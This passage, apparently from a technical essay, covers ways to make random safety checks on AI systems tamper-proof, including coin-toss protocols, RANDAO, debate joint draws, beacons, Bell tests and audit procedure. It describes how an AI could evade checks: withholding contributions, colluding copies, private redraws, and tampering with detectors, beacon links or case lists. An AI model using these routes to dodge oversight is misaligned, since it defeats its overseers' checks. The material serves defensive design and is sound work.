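In Blum's protocol, the parties sign their messages, and if one of them stops, a judge orders it to finish. Overseers could similarly treat every refusal by the AI as if the draw had called for a check. This works when they know which result the AI wants to avoid. It would be harder with a counterfactual oracle, which may want either more or fewer erasures.

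Giving the overseers Alice's role also helps. The AI then has to send its number before it knows anything about the result, so it cannot reject a bad draw by refusing to continue. If it sends nothing, the overseers can use 0 as its number, and their own number keeps the draw uniform.

Neither remedy is available when two parties distrust each other equally and have no judge. In *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, Moran, Naor and Segev (2015) point out that an adversary who controls the communication channel can block messages, so they require the honest party to output a bit even if the other party disappears. An AI that controlled the channel could make a refusal to continue look like a network fault.

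### The bias that remains

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no two-party protocol can meet this requirement perfectly. If the two parties exchange messages in r rounds and always agree when both are honest, one of them can bias the other's result by at least

1 / (8r + 2).

With 100 rounds, that raises a 50% chance to at least 50.12%.

The proof rests on what each party would output if the other stopped responding. Before the first message, these two fallback results are independent, so if both are fair they match half the time. After the last message, they always match. The rate of agreement must therefore rise from 50% to 100% over 2r messages, so at least one message must raise it by 1/(4r) or more. Around that message, one party's fallback carries information about the final result that the other's does not. A cheater can compute its own fallback, continue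 if the value suits it and quit otherwise. This biases the result without breaking any cryptography, so stronger cryptography cannot prevent it.

One way to reduce the bias is to run Blum's protocol many times and take the majority result. If one party quits, the other replaces the missing results with its own coin tosses. Quitting at a chosen moment changes the balance by at most one vote, which matters only when the other votes are nearly tied. With r rounds, the remaining bias is of order 1/√r, still much more than Cleve's minimum.

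Moran and colleagues closed this gap with a protocol whose bias is at most 1/(4r − c), where c is a fixed constant. The parties first create two hidden lists of bits together, then uncover one entry of each list per round. The entries are unrelated coin tosses until a secret round, and from that round on every entry is the true result. If one party quits, the other outputs the last bit it saw. A cheater who sees an unwelcome bit cannot tell whether it is the true result or an unrelated toss, and gains only by quitting at exactly the right round.

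They also extend the protocol to events with other probabilities. For an event of probability q, the honest party's result is within about

q(1 − q) / r

of what it should be, if r is large enough for the constant to be negligible. A 1% check drawn in 100 rounds would therefore still happen about 0.99% of the time, compared with 0.01% under a single free redraw. But a hundred rounds is a lot of communication for one decision, and Moran and colleagues left a version efficient enough for practical use as an open problem.

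All these two-party protocols give computational guarantees. Moran and colleagues recount that Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved that even Blum's weaker kind of fairness requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An AI with unlimited computing power could reverse any such function.

If more than half of the parties are honest and everyone can broadcast to everyone else, complete fairness is possible. Each party can divide its contribution into shares beforehand, so that any majority can reconstruct it but a minority learns nothing. A party that refuses to reveal its number then achieves nothing, because the others can recover it. Some randomness beacons run by several organisations rely on this idea. Cleve showed that complete fairness is impossible if half of the parties are dishonest, because the dishonest half can be treated as one player and the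 honest half as another, and the two-party theorem then applies.

### Votes among many players

Commitments do not work against an opponent who can break any code. Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, asked how well a group can toss a coin without them. In their model, all messages are public, and the dishonest players have unlimited computing power and choose their messages after seeing everyone else's in the same round. Adding the contributions is then the worst possible method, because one dishonest player can always set the total. The group needs a rule under which no single message has much effect on the result.

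The obvious method is a majority vote. If 101 players each toss a fair coin, any one of them decides the result only when the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. A dishonest player can therefore raise the probability of its preferred result from 50% to 54%. Ten dishonest players can raise it to about 85%, and twenty to about 99%. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park explain in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* that a majority vote among n players can withstand a number of dishonest players proportional to √n.

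Ben-Or and Linial found voting rules that are considerably more robust than a simple majority vote. One such rule puts the players in groups of three, takes the majority in each group, then groups the winning votes in threes, and so on until one vote remains. With 59,049 players there are ten levels. A player decides the result only if the other two votes in its group disagree at every level, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. In a simple majority vote with the same number of players, the probability is 0.33%.

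In 1988, Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial found a limit on all such rules, which Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026) summarise in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*. If each of n players sends one bit and the result is fair, at least one player has a probability of order (log n)/n or more of deciding it. Adding that player to a coalition and fixing its vote moves the odds in the desired direction. Repeating this step produces a coalition of order n/log n that can almost always force whichever result it prefers. Miklós Ajtai and Linial later showed that some rules withstand coalitions of order n/(log n)². For a million players, ignoring the unknown constants, these coalition sizes are about 50,000 and 2,500.

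For almost forty years, nobody knew whether longer messages would make it possible to tolerate a fixed share of dishonest players, such as 1%. The argument for single bits fails for longer messages. Suppose each of n players names a number from 0 to n − 1, and the result is "no" if anybody names 0 and "yes" otherwise. Any player can force a "no", but a small coalition can barely raise the chance of a "yes", because everyone else also has to avoid 0. With 1,000 players choosing at random, the probability of "yes" is 36.8%, and ten dishonest players can raise it only to 37.1%.

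A rule of this kind could suit oversight if "no" meant that people check the answer, because an AI that controlled a few of the players could cause extra checks but could hardly prevent any. The rule would not suit a counterfactual oracle that gains from extra erasures.

Ehud Friedgut conjectured in 2004 that a small coalition can always force at least one of the two results, "yes" or "no". Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved this in September 2026, for messages of any length, with a coalition of order n/√(log n). In their proof, they keep fixing players' messages to make "no" more likely for as long as each step helps noticeably. If "no" becomes almost certain, the players whose messages were fixed form the coalition. If the steps stop helping before then, no remaining player has much power to cause a "no", and a different small coalition can force a "yes".

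Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, soon reduced the coalition's size to order n/(ε log n), where ε is the probability that the coalition fails. ChatGPT-6 Astra found the shorter proof after Friedgut suggested which mathematical tools to try. For any fixed ε, longer messages therefore do not stop a coalition of order n/log n from forcing one of the two results. If a fixed percentage of players is dishonest, a single-round vote fails once the group is large enough, but the size at which this happens is not known because the constants are unknown.

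Protocols with several rounds can do better. According to *Lower Bounds for Leader Election and Collective Coin Flipping, Revisited* (2025), most of them first elect a leader, who then tosses a coin alone. They aim only to make the leader honest with some fixed probability, so the coin need not be nearly fair. If the leader is honest at least a quarter of the time, a check meant to happen in 1% of cases happens in at least 0.25%, so dishonest players could prevent most of the checks but not all of them.

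### What withholding is worth in Ethereum

The cryptocurrency Ethereum runs a joint draw in which a participant can earn money by refusing to contribute. Participants, called validators, deposit currency as a stake, and the system randomly chooses them to propose blocks of transactions, with probability proportional to their stakes. Each 12-second slot has one proposer, and 32 slots make up an epoch. The random choices come from a running value called RANDAO. eth2book's *Technical Overview* describes RANDAO as an accumulator that uses XOR to mix in a contribution from each block's proposer.

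Each proposer's contribution is a hash of their signature on the epoch number, and only one valid signature exists, so they cannot choose the contribution freely. But a proposer can withhold their block, which leaves the RANDAO value unchanged. Someone who controls the last k slots of an epoch can therefore compute 2^k possible values and select the one that assigns them the most slots in a later epoch. They lose the reward for every block they withhold.

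Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated the best possible manipulation strategy, assuming that everyone else is honest. Someone with 5% of the stake could propose 5.048% of the blocks, someone with 10% could propose 10.19%, and someone with 20% could propose 20.68%. The gain from a single opportunity can be much larger. *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation* found that Lido, a large staking service, could have had 16 slots in one epoch instead of 7 by deliberately missing slots two epochs earlier.

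In *Forking the RANDAO*, Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues describe a stronger strategy in which a validator also gets other people's blocks discarded. Combined with withholding, it might double the number of extra slots. They examined Ethereum's records in January 2025 and found no statistically significant traces of either kind of manipulation.

The incentive to manipulate the result depends on what a block is worth. In one model from Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg's *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026), a run of five or more consecutive blocks earns a bonus worth ten blocks. Someone with 20% of the stake then gains 4.8% over honest behaviour, compared with 3.4% when all blocks pay the same. The gain also grows if part of a missed block's reward passes to the next proposer. They found that longer epochs would reduce the gain, and that large enough penalties for missing the last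 slots could make honesty the best strategy.

Ethereum's RANDAO value can be unsafe for a safety draw even though manipulating it brings only small gains within Ethereum. An AI that controlled the last proposer could choose between two values, which would let it cut the chance of a check from 1% to 0.01%. If it controlled the last two slots, it could choose among four values, and the check would happen about once in a hundred million attempts. The AI would lose one or more block rewards, but avoiding a check might be worth far more to it.

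Another proposed remedy is to pass the combined value through a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a known length of time. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding computers does not speed it up, but anyone can verify the answer quickly. If the calculation takes ten minutes and the last proposer has only seconds to publish, that proposer has to decide whether to publish before learning what either choice would produce.

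A proposer with a long run of final slots has more time, so the delay must exceed the longest plausible run; a whole epoch lasts 384 seconds. The designers also have to estimate how much faster the adversary's hardware might be. If an AI's chip performed each step a hundred times as fast as expected, a ten-minute delay would shrink to six seconds.

### The joint draw in debate

The debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses a joint draw at every step. Model A carries out a long task, some of whose steps depend on human judgement, and model B looks for mistakes. When A reaches a question for a human, it states the probability p that a person would say yes. The debate then needs a simulated answer that is "yes" with that probability. Each model asks a separate copy of its opponent for a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol computes

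z = (z_A + z_B) mod 1,

which means that it adds the numbers and drops any whole part. The answer is "yes" if z is at most p. With p = 0.75 and the numbers 0.62 and 0.91, the sum is 1.53, so z is 0.53 and the answer is "yes".

If B thinks A has stated a false probability, it can stop the debate, and the verifier then tests the probability by repeatedly asking people that question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) still uses the same protocol, including its joint draw.

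The proof assumes that the honest debater's number is uniform and independent of everything else in the protocol, so the sum is uniform whatever the dishonest debater contributes. The protocol relies on the copies being unable to communicate, rather than on commitments, to prevent either from adjusting its number to the other's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running several copies of the same language model, or using one copy and deleting the earlier messages from its input.

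Deleting messages stops a copy from reading the other copy's number, but it can still guess the number, because two copies of one model have the same parameters and the same skewed habits when they pick random numbers. Suppose a model answers 0.42 in 78% of cases, as often as GPT-4o chose 42. If two copies answer separately, z is 0.84 in at least 61% of rounds. A question that people would answer "yes" 75% of the time would then usually get the answer "no".

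A dishonest debater could exploit this habit by asking itself the same question to find out what its opponent is likely to say. If it then contributed 0.60, z would be 0.02 in 78% of rounds, and even a question with a 3% chance of "yes" would usually be answered "yes". The honest debater would have followed its instructions as well as it could, but it would not have supplied the independent number that the proof requires.

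Better random numbers do not necessarily make the copies independent. If both run on the same server and their samplers start from the same seed, they may produce identical numbers. Copies of one model might also cooperate without exchanging messages, because each can work out what the other would do. In that case neither copy chooses its number honestly, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

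Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof in the language Lean. It uses external randomness instead of the debaters' numbers. Overseers could do the same with a generator that neither model can reach. They could also keep the debaters' numbers and add one of their own, as long as they choose it independently and keep it secret until both debaters have submitted theirs.

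A fair draw still leaves A some control over the odds, because A states p and the protocol has to tolerate small errors. When changing every human probability by one percentage point changes the final probability by at most one point, B is supposed to object only if p differs from its own estimate by at least a third of a point. The proof shows that such errors change the final probability by at most 1/150. But Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use the same freedom to convey information about an unrelated matter, and that the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the verdict is correct.

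### Challenges computed from the prover's own message

Joint draws require both parties to be present, but in 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way for a prover to work alone. Normally the prover sends a message, such as a commitment to a long computation, and the verifier replies with a random challenge, such as a list of steps to reveal. In the Fiat-Shamir method, the prover applies a cryptographic hash function to its message and uses the output as the challenge. Anyone can later recompute the hash and confirm that the prover revealed the right steps.

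The prover must still settle on a message before it can compute the challenge. If it then changes the message to suit the challenge, the challenge changes too. But no one contributes fresh randomness, so the method depends entirely on the hash function behaving unpredictably.

It also gives the prover as many redraws as it can compute. A prover that gets an unfavorable challenge can change an unimportant detail of its message, such as the spacing, and hash again, and nobody sees the discarded attempts. In the earlier example of 60 random checks, a cheating prover escapes 4.6% of the time, so it would need about 22 attempts on average to find a challenge that lets it escape.

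Such systems aim for 128 bits of security because a prover can retry privately, whereas Guan and colleagues accept 40 bits with a live verifier. At a billion attempts a second, a computer would need about 18 minutes to overcome 40 bits and about 10^22 years to overcome 128.

Even a large margin against retries leaves some risk. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that, in a standard type of proof system, someone who can design the computation may be able to prove a false result about it, whichever hash function the system uses. This matters for oversight if the AI writes the program whose output it has to prove. Overseers who are present while the AI works can avoid both retries and this attack by drawing the challenge themselves after receiving the AI's message.

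## Public beacons and randomness certified by physics

Overseers who draw a challenge themselves cannot easily prove to others that they drew it fairly. A randomness beacon addresses this by publishing signed random values at fixed times. Nobody should be able to know a value before it is published, and anyone can check afterwards which value the beacon published. A lottery, an election audit or a court that assigns cases to judges can use a number that none of the people involved chose.

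A beacon's values are public as soon as they are published, and NIST warns users never to use them as secret cryptographic keys. An AI with internet access can read a value as soon as the overseers can. This does no harm if the AI has already committed to the work that the value will be used to test, as in the protocols that open random positions in a committed list. But a beacon would not suit the wristband robot in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, which must keep serving drinks without knowing which visitors the human checked.

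### The NIST beacon

NIST's beacon publishes 512 random bits every minute. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes its design, in which every value combines the output of at least two generators. The beacon signs and dates each output, called a pulse, and includes a hash of the previous one. Altering an old pulse would break the chain of hashes, so anyone with a copy of a later pulse could detect the change. Because pulses also contain links to older ones, fewer than 200 are enough to verify the connection between two pulses 50 years apart.

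The signature proves where a pulse came from but not how the operator made it. A dishonest operator, or an intruder with the same access, could compute next year's pulses now and pass them to an accomplice. The beacon can limit this by mixing in unpredictable outside values, because nobody can compute the later pulses until those values are known. The operator can still see the next few pulses early. It could also prepare several candidates in private and publish the one it prefers.

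Kelsey and colleagues therefore explain how to combine two beacons. Each pulse contains a commitment to a random value that the beacon reveals a minute later. The user collects a pulse from each beacon, waits for the next pair, checks the revealed values against the commitments and hashes everything together. If at least one beacon is honest, neither can predict the result or steer it by changing its value.

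A dishonest beacon could still wait for the other one to reveal its value, compute the result and then fail to publish its own. The 2019 draft tells users to abandon the attempt if this happens, and leaves the handling of gaps among several beacons to a later document. If the overseers tried again, the dishonest beacon would get a redraw. They could instead treat a missing pulse as an order to check, as they would if an AI refused to reveal its number.

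### drand and its divided key

drand is a beacon that a group of organisations, the League of Entropy, runs together. According to drand's *Security Model*, the members' computers, or nodes, jointly create a signing key and each keeps only a share of it. In every round, each node uses its share to produce a partial signature. Once enough nodes have done so, anyone can combine the parts into a complete signature, which supplies the random value. The number of nodes required, the threshold, must be more than half of the total.

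Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the nodes cannot influence the value. Attackers who controlled a threshold of nodes could compute every future value and so predict any safety draw based on those values, but they could not change the values or rig the draw. Anyone who controlled NIST's beacon could both predict its values and influence them.

The members can replace their shares without changing the key, so a thief who has stolen fewer shares than the threshold must start again. Replacing the shares does not help once a thief has obtained enough to meet the threshold, because the same key will produce the same future values. The members would then have to create a new key and start a new chain.

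An attacker can do some damage with a single node. Suppose there are 20 nodes with a threshold of 11, and the attacker controls one node and knocks nine others offline. The ten remaining honest nodes send out their partial signatures, and the attacker adds the eleventh in private. It then knows the value before anyone else and can decide when to release it. If ten nodes go offline, nobody can produce a value.

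Drand adds no new physical randomness after its nodes create the key. It is in effect a deterministic generator whose seed is split among the nodes, so its guarantee is computational. The guarantee also assumes that the operators do not conspire, which is more plausible when the nodes belong to organisations with different owners and software than when they are several servers that one AI could reach.

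### How a Bell test works

Users of either beacon have to trust someone's description of the equipment. A Bell test lets experimenters certify that bits are unpredictable without knowing how the devices that produced them work.

The test uses two stations, which physicists usually call Alice and Bob. In each trial, a source sends one of a pair of entangled particles to each station. Entangled particles can give results more closely related than any prior arrangement between them would allow. Each station then uses a fresh random bit, its setting, to choose between two measurements, and its device returns +1 or −1. After many trials, the experimenters calculate E(x, y), the average product of the two results when Alice's setting was x and Bob's was y. The score is

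S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1).

Suppose that the devices contain lists of prepared answers. In a given trial, Alice's device would answer a₀ or a₁, depending on its setting, and Bob's would answer b₀ or b₁. Such a list contributes

a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁)

to the score. Since b₀ and b₁ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The total is therefore 2 or −2, and no mixture of lists can average more than 2. Quantum theory allows scores up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

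An outsider who could predict every result would in effect possess such a list, so a score above 2 rules out perfect prediction. The size of the excess determines how good her predictions can be. Bierhorst, Knill and colleagues (2018), in *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals*, use the fact that any two devices that cannot signal to each other behave like a mixture of two types. Devices of one type follow lists and score at most 2. Devices of the other type can score up to 4, but given the settings, each result is a fair coin toss. If f is the share of trials of the second type, then

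S ≤ 2(1 − f) + 4f, so f ≥ (S − 2)/2.

The outsider can be certain of the results in the first type of trial and is right half the time in the second, so her average chance of guessing correctly is at most 1 − f/2 = 3/2 − S/4.

| Score | Smallest share of coin-toss trials | Outsider's best guess | Min-entropy per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2.271 | 13.6% | 93.2% | 0.10 bits |
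| 2.828 | 41.4% | 79.3% | 0.33 bits |

These limits hold even if quantum theory is wrong. If it is right, the limits are tighter, and at the maximum score an outsider has only a 50% chance of guessing either station's result. The limits also do not depend on the outsider's computing power, so the guarantee is information-theoretic.

All of this assumes that neither device receives information about the other's setting before it answers. If Bob's device had Alice's setting, the pair could use prepared answers and still score 4. Shielding the stations might fail, so experimenters rely on distance instead. Light takes 624 nanoseconds to travel between stations 187 metres apart. If both stations choose their settings and record their results in less time than that, no signal about one setting can reach the other station in time, whatever is inside the devices.

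The experimenters also have to count every trial. If they discarded trials in which no photon was detected, a device could fake a high score on the rest by reporting no detection whenever its setting would lower the score. In photon experiments, they therefore count "no detection" as a result, which works only if the equipment loses few photons.

### The 2018 experiment and CURBy

Bierhorst and colleagues ran such a test at NIST with stations 187 metres apart. Bob's station finished each measurement 294 nanoseconds before a light-speed signal about Alice's setting could have arrived, and Alice's finished with 424 nanoseconds to spare. The equipment detected 75.5% of the photons, above the 71.5% that the test required.

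Few trials contained a photon pair, so the team needed a sensitive way to measure small departures from prepared answers. They gave each trial a factor based on its settings and results, then multiplied the factors. For devices that follow prepared answers, the average factor is at most 1, so the chance that the product ever reaches 1.5 × 10^32 is at most one in 1.5 × 10^32. In the best run, the product passed that threshold after about 55 million trials. An extractor then produced 1,024 bits within 10^−12 of uniform. The whole run took less than ten minutes, while an earlier experiment had needed about a month to collect data containing at most 42 bits.

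That run used 110 million random bits to choose its settings, over 100,000 times as many as it produced. This can still be worthwhile because the settings need not be secret. If the devices come from a trusted maker and outsiders can no longer access them, the settings can come from a public beacon and the output will still be private.

The settings for this demonstration came from the insecure Mersenne Twister. Bierhorst and colleagues argued that their own devices had no means of predicting its output, but acknowledged that devices from an untrusted supplier would require settings that nobody could predict.

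CURBy, the University of Colorado's beacon, turned this experiment into a public service in October 2023. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes how three parties share the work. The university first publishes the rules for analysing the data. NIST then runs about 15 million Bell trials in a minute, publishes a hash of the data and sends the data privately to the university. If the data contain enough min-entropy, the university commits to using drand's next value as the seed for an extractor, which produces 512 bits.

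The order of these steps prevents any one party from choosing the output. NIST fixes the data before anyone knows the seed, and drand's nodes do not see the data. Each party records its steps in a hash chain, and the Twine protocol links the chains by including hashes from one in another. To rewrite an old record without detection, a dishonest party would have to alter the other parties' records too.

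In its first 40 days, CURBy produced a value in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, and software errors in the timing equipment caused most of the failures. Accumulating the required 820 bits of min-entropy took an average of 10.8 seconds and about 3,300 trials per bit. Processing took much longer, and 95% of pulses in normal operation appeared between 207 and 328 seconds after the request. The detectors needed a daily cooling cycle, so the Bell test was available for only about 17 hours a day. Requests made during that cycle took about seven hours.

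CURBy's stations are only about 110 metres apart, so the timing is tighter than in 2018. In the worst trials, the stations recorded their results 31 and 49 nanoseconds before a signal could have interfered. To establish these margins, the team had to trust the clocks, the circuits that marked the start of each random choice, and distances they measured by tape.

The extractor's seed also weakens the claim that physics alone guarantees the result. The extractor needs about 250,000 seed bits, which software generates from drand's 512 bits with a hash function. Kavuri and colleagues certify the output with an error of 2^−64, but they treat the expanded seed as uniform when it can be, at best, computationally indistinguishable from uniform.

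| Beacon | Whom the user has to trust | What dishonest operators could do |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | NIST and its equipment | Learn values early and choose among candidates |
| drand | Enough independent nodes to prevent a dishonest threshold | With a threshold of nodes, learn every future value but change none |
| CURBy | NIST for the measurements, the university for processing, drand for the seed | Invalidate the physical certificate by faking data, but not choose the output alone |

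Someone far away cannot tell from CURBy's records whether a Bell test took place, because a computer given both settings can generate results with any score up to 4. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* therefore describes Bell tests as assuring the people who operate the experiment. If an AI laboratory ran its own Bell test, the certificate would convince the laboratory's overseers but not necessarily the public.

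### Whether the settings are free

A Bell test needs random settings to certify randomness, which looks circular. The test partly resolves this by expanding a small amount of good randomness into more. The harder problem is dealing with settings that are slightly predictable.

A list of prepared answers does as well as possible for three of the four combinations of settings and as badly as possible for the fourth. If the devices know that one combination is unlikely in the next trial, they can use a list that fails only there. Suppose an adversary can shift each setting bit by μ from a probability of ½, in whichever direction it likes. It can then reduce the probability of the bad combination to (½ − μ)², and prepared answers can score

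S = 4 − 8(½ − μ)².

With no bias this gives 2, as before. With μ = 0.035, prepared answers can score 2.27, and with μ = 0.117 they can match the quantum maximum. An AI that could give each setting a 62% chance of taking a chosen value could therefore fake a perfect Bell test.

Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner showed in *Free randomness can be amplified* (2011) that the problem can be solved if the bias is small. They considered a Santha-Vazirani source, for which no fixed extractor works. Their method uses the weak bits to choose settings for a Bell test with many possible measurements, and takes its output from the quantum devices. According to *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026), the method works for any bias below 0.058, which means each bit's probability of being 1 stays between 44.2% and 55.8%. Later theoretical work extended amplification to any source of this type whose bits are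 not completely determined.

The original analysis assumed that the weak source had no hidden connection with the devices. *Amplifying the randomness of weak sources correlated with devices* (2016) drops this assumption, but proves security only up to a bias of 0.0132 and only for a certain class of attacks. An AI that influenced both the settings and the devices could create such a connection.

Kulikov, Storz and colleagues at ETH Zurich (*Device-Independent Randomness Amplification*, 2024) carried out amplification with two superconducting circuits, cooled to about 0.015 degrees above absolute zero and joined by a 30-metre link. They report 1.34 billion trials over about nine hours, with an average score of 2.271, from which they extracted 20,431,465 bits within 10^−12 of uniform. The proof allows each input bit a bias of up to 0.75 percentage points, even given everything the adversary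 knows. The manufacturer of their random number generators specified a bias below 0.001 points, well within that limit. Ordinary coin tosses have a same-side bias of 0.8 points, so they would have narrowly exceeded it.

Physicists have also tried to make it implausible that anything arranged the settings in advance. In *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars* (2018), telescopes collected light from two quasars, the bright centres of remote galaxies, and the colour of each arriving photon selected a setting. The light had left the nearer quasar almost eight billion years earlier. The scores still exceeded the limit for prepared answers, so anything that coordinated the settings with the devices would have to have acted at least that long ago, unless something had altered the light on its way or in the telescope.

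For a safety draw, the telescope is a more serious concern than the quasar. An AI could not have influenced a quasar billions of years ago, but it might alter the detector or the program that turns colours into bits. The cosmic experiment also counted only detected photons and assumed that they were a fair sample. That assumption is reasonable when studying nature, but not when an AI may have tampered with the equipment. Combining two good local generators with XOR, and keeping both out of the AI's reach, is likely to be safer than using a telescope on a network. CURBy XORs two generators at one of its stations, and its analysis tolerates a small remaining bias in the settings.

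No experiment can remove the assumption that the settings are independent. If a single cause in the distant past had determined every setting and every result, any score would be possible. Bierhorst and colleagues accept that this independence is ultimately untestable, but most scientific experiments depend on the same premise. Overseers can reasonably ignore a cause that predates computers and concentrate on what an AI could have influenced.

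### Certified randomness from a remote quantum computer

A user who cannot inspect two distant stations might instead test a single quantum computer over the internet. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that ordinary computers cannot imitate the quantum one quickly enough, rather than on the distance between devices.

Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, did this with Quantinuum's H2-1, which had 56 qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. They sent it random sequences of operations, called circuits, and it returned one 56-bit string for each. A circuit makes some strings more likely than others, but the output is random even on a perfect quantum computer. Simulating one circuit would have taken Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, about 100 seconds. The quantum computer had to answer within 2.2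 seconds on average.

After collecting 30,010 strings, the team picked 1,522 at random and used four supercomputers to calculate how likely each had been. They then computed a score that is about 1 for a perfect quantum computer and about 0 for strings unrelated to the circuits. H2-1 scored 0.32, above the required 0.3. The random choice of which strings to check is itself a safety-critical draw, because a server that knew the choice in advance could answer only those strings properly.

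A dishonest server might take some strings from a quantum computer and simulate the others, and it could reproduce the simulated strings later. The number of certified bits therefore depends on how much computing power the adversary has. The table shows the guarantee with a permitted error of one in a million.

| Adversary's computing power | Certified share of the 1.68 million raw bits |
|---|---|
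| Equal to Frontier | 12% |
| Twice Frontier | 9% |
| Four times Frontier | 4% (71,313 bits) |
| Six times Frontier | Less than 0.5% |

An AI with access to a large training cluster might exceed the last of these limits. Liu and colleagues also considered only adversaries that either run a circuit honestly or simulate it by known methods, and they described their assumptions as too restrictive for immediate practical use. The run produced about one bit per second, and checking it took far more computing power than most users have. The circuits came from a 32-bit seed, which is much too short if an adversary can search for it, so a practical version would need a longer one.

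A later experiment greatly reduced the time available for cheating. In *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*, Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) used 64 qubits of Quantinuum's newer Helios processor, sending each circuit one layer at a time and holding back the choice of final measurement until the quantum state was ready. The whole exchange took about 0.9 seconds, but an adversary could not begin a useful simulation until the last instruction arrived, on average 30 milliseconds before the reply. Light travels 9,000 kilometres in that time, so a computer more than 4,500 kilometres away could not have received the instruction and answered.

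Helios returned strings for all but 53 of 23,651 circuits within 40 milliseconds and scored 0.586 on the 11,961 that the team checked. The team then used the strings to amplify a weak source whose min-entropy was less than half its length, whereas the Zurich experiment had required about 98%. However, the Helios guarantee depends on limits to the adversary's computing power. Those limits need to hold only while the protocol runs, so a faster simulation method discovered later would not make the earlier bits predictable.

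*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) objects to certificates based on extrapolating from small quantum circuits to large ones. The small-scale results might come from a classical simulation, and the larger circuits might perform worse than expected. This objection is weaker for the two Quantinuum experiments, because supercomputers checked some of the full-size circuits directly. The more serious risk for them is a faster way to imitate the circuits, and AI has recently become good at finding improved algorithms.

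Theorists are trying to replace the assumption with a firmer one. *Unconditional Certified Randomness without Structure* (2026) studies protocols in which one quantum device produces a checkable answer without back-and-forth. The earlier security proof for this approach depended on an unproven mathematical conjecture. *Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) designs a public beacon around a single untrusted quantum device, with a proof that treats a hash function as perfectly random. The beacon would still need a separate mechanism to keep the operator publishing, since a certificate cannot stop the operator from withholding a result it dislikes.

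### What certification leaves uncovered

A Bell score limits what an outsider could have predicted without access to the results, but it gives no protection if the results leak. A dishonest device could transmit its result by radio after a trial without affecting the score. Bierhorst and colleagues therefore assume that the adversary is physically isolated from the devices and sees none of the data during the protocol.

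Someone with a leaked copy of CURBy's raw data could calculate the output as soon as drand published the seed, perhaps minutes before CURBy published the result. An AI should therefore commit to its work before drand publishes the seed. Someone who had faked the Bell data would also have to wait for drand, unless they controlled enough of its nodes to predict the seed.

Ordinary computers record the results, calculate the score, run the extractor and publish the output. An AI that could alter the recorded results could produce any score, and one that could alter the final program could replace the output after a genuine test. Publishing hashes and data lets others repeat the calculation, but it cannot show whether the results were recorded correctly. Debian's and Juniper's failures both occurred in ordinary software, so a Bell test would not have prevented either. It would be more useful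 against a hidden change to the source itself, such as the altered transistors that Becker and colleagues studied.

The last step is the overseers' own connection to the beacon. An AI that controls this connection can delay a pulse or replace it with an old one. The overseers' software should therefore verify each pulse's signature, date and position in the chain, using a public key obtained by another route. If the AI can alter the machine that runs this software, the AI can bypass these checks and supply its own number.

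## Tying the draw to the safety decision

An AI that can neither predict nor influence a random number could still influence any step in turning that number into a decision about a particular piece of work. To prevent this, overseers can fix the list of cases and the selection rule, make the AI's work final, draw once, convert the number into a decision, carry out the decision, and record it, in that order.

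Election officials follow much the same order when they audit vote counts. In one type of risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the voting system's record of them. They keep adding ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest probability that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) caps the risk limit at 5% for statewide contests audited in this way and describes each step.

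### Fixing the list and the rule

An election audit takes its list of cases from the ballot manifest, which records how many ballots each batch contains and where the county stores them. Colorado counties must keep the manifest independently of the voting system and confirm that the two agree on the number of ballots. An audit cannot select a ballot that is missing from the list. Similarly, an AI that compiled the list of its own work could leave out some of that work to keep people from checking it. Overseers can avoid this by taking the list from a separate record, such as a log kept by the servers that deliver the AI's answers.

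Colorado counties send the manifest and a hash of it to the state by the tenth day after the election, three days before officials draw the random seed. The gap is shorter under Washington State Legislature's *WAC 434-261-116*, where counties submit manifests by the sixth day and officials choose the seed on the seventh.

If the list could still change after the draw, adding a dummy entry at the top would move every other item down one place, and the same random numbers would select a different sample. Anyone able to edit the list could keep changing it until the sample contained none of the errors, just as a prover can retry a hashed challenge in private.

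Colorado's rule does not require counties to publish the manifest, so the public has to trust officials not to accept a different one after the draw. Publishing the manifest's hash before the draw and the manifest itself afterwards would let anyone confirm that the manifest had not changed.

The selection rule also has to be fixed before the draw. Suppose overseers want to check 5% of answers and draw a number from 0 to 99. They could order a check when the number is below 5 or when it is 95 or above. Someone who chose between these rules after seeing the number could prevent every check, because no number satisfies both. Colorado, for example, publishes the risk limits for its election audits at least 32 days before election day and chooses the contests to audit by the Friday after it.

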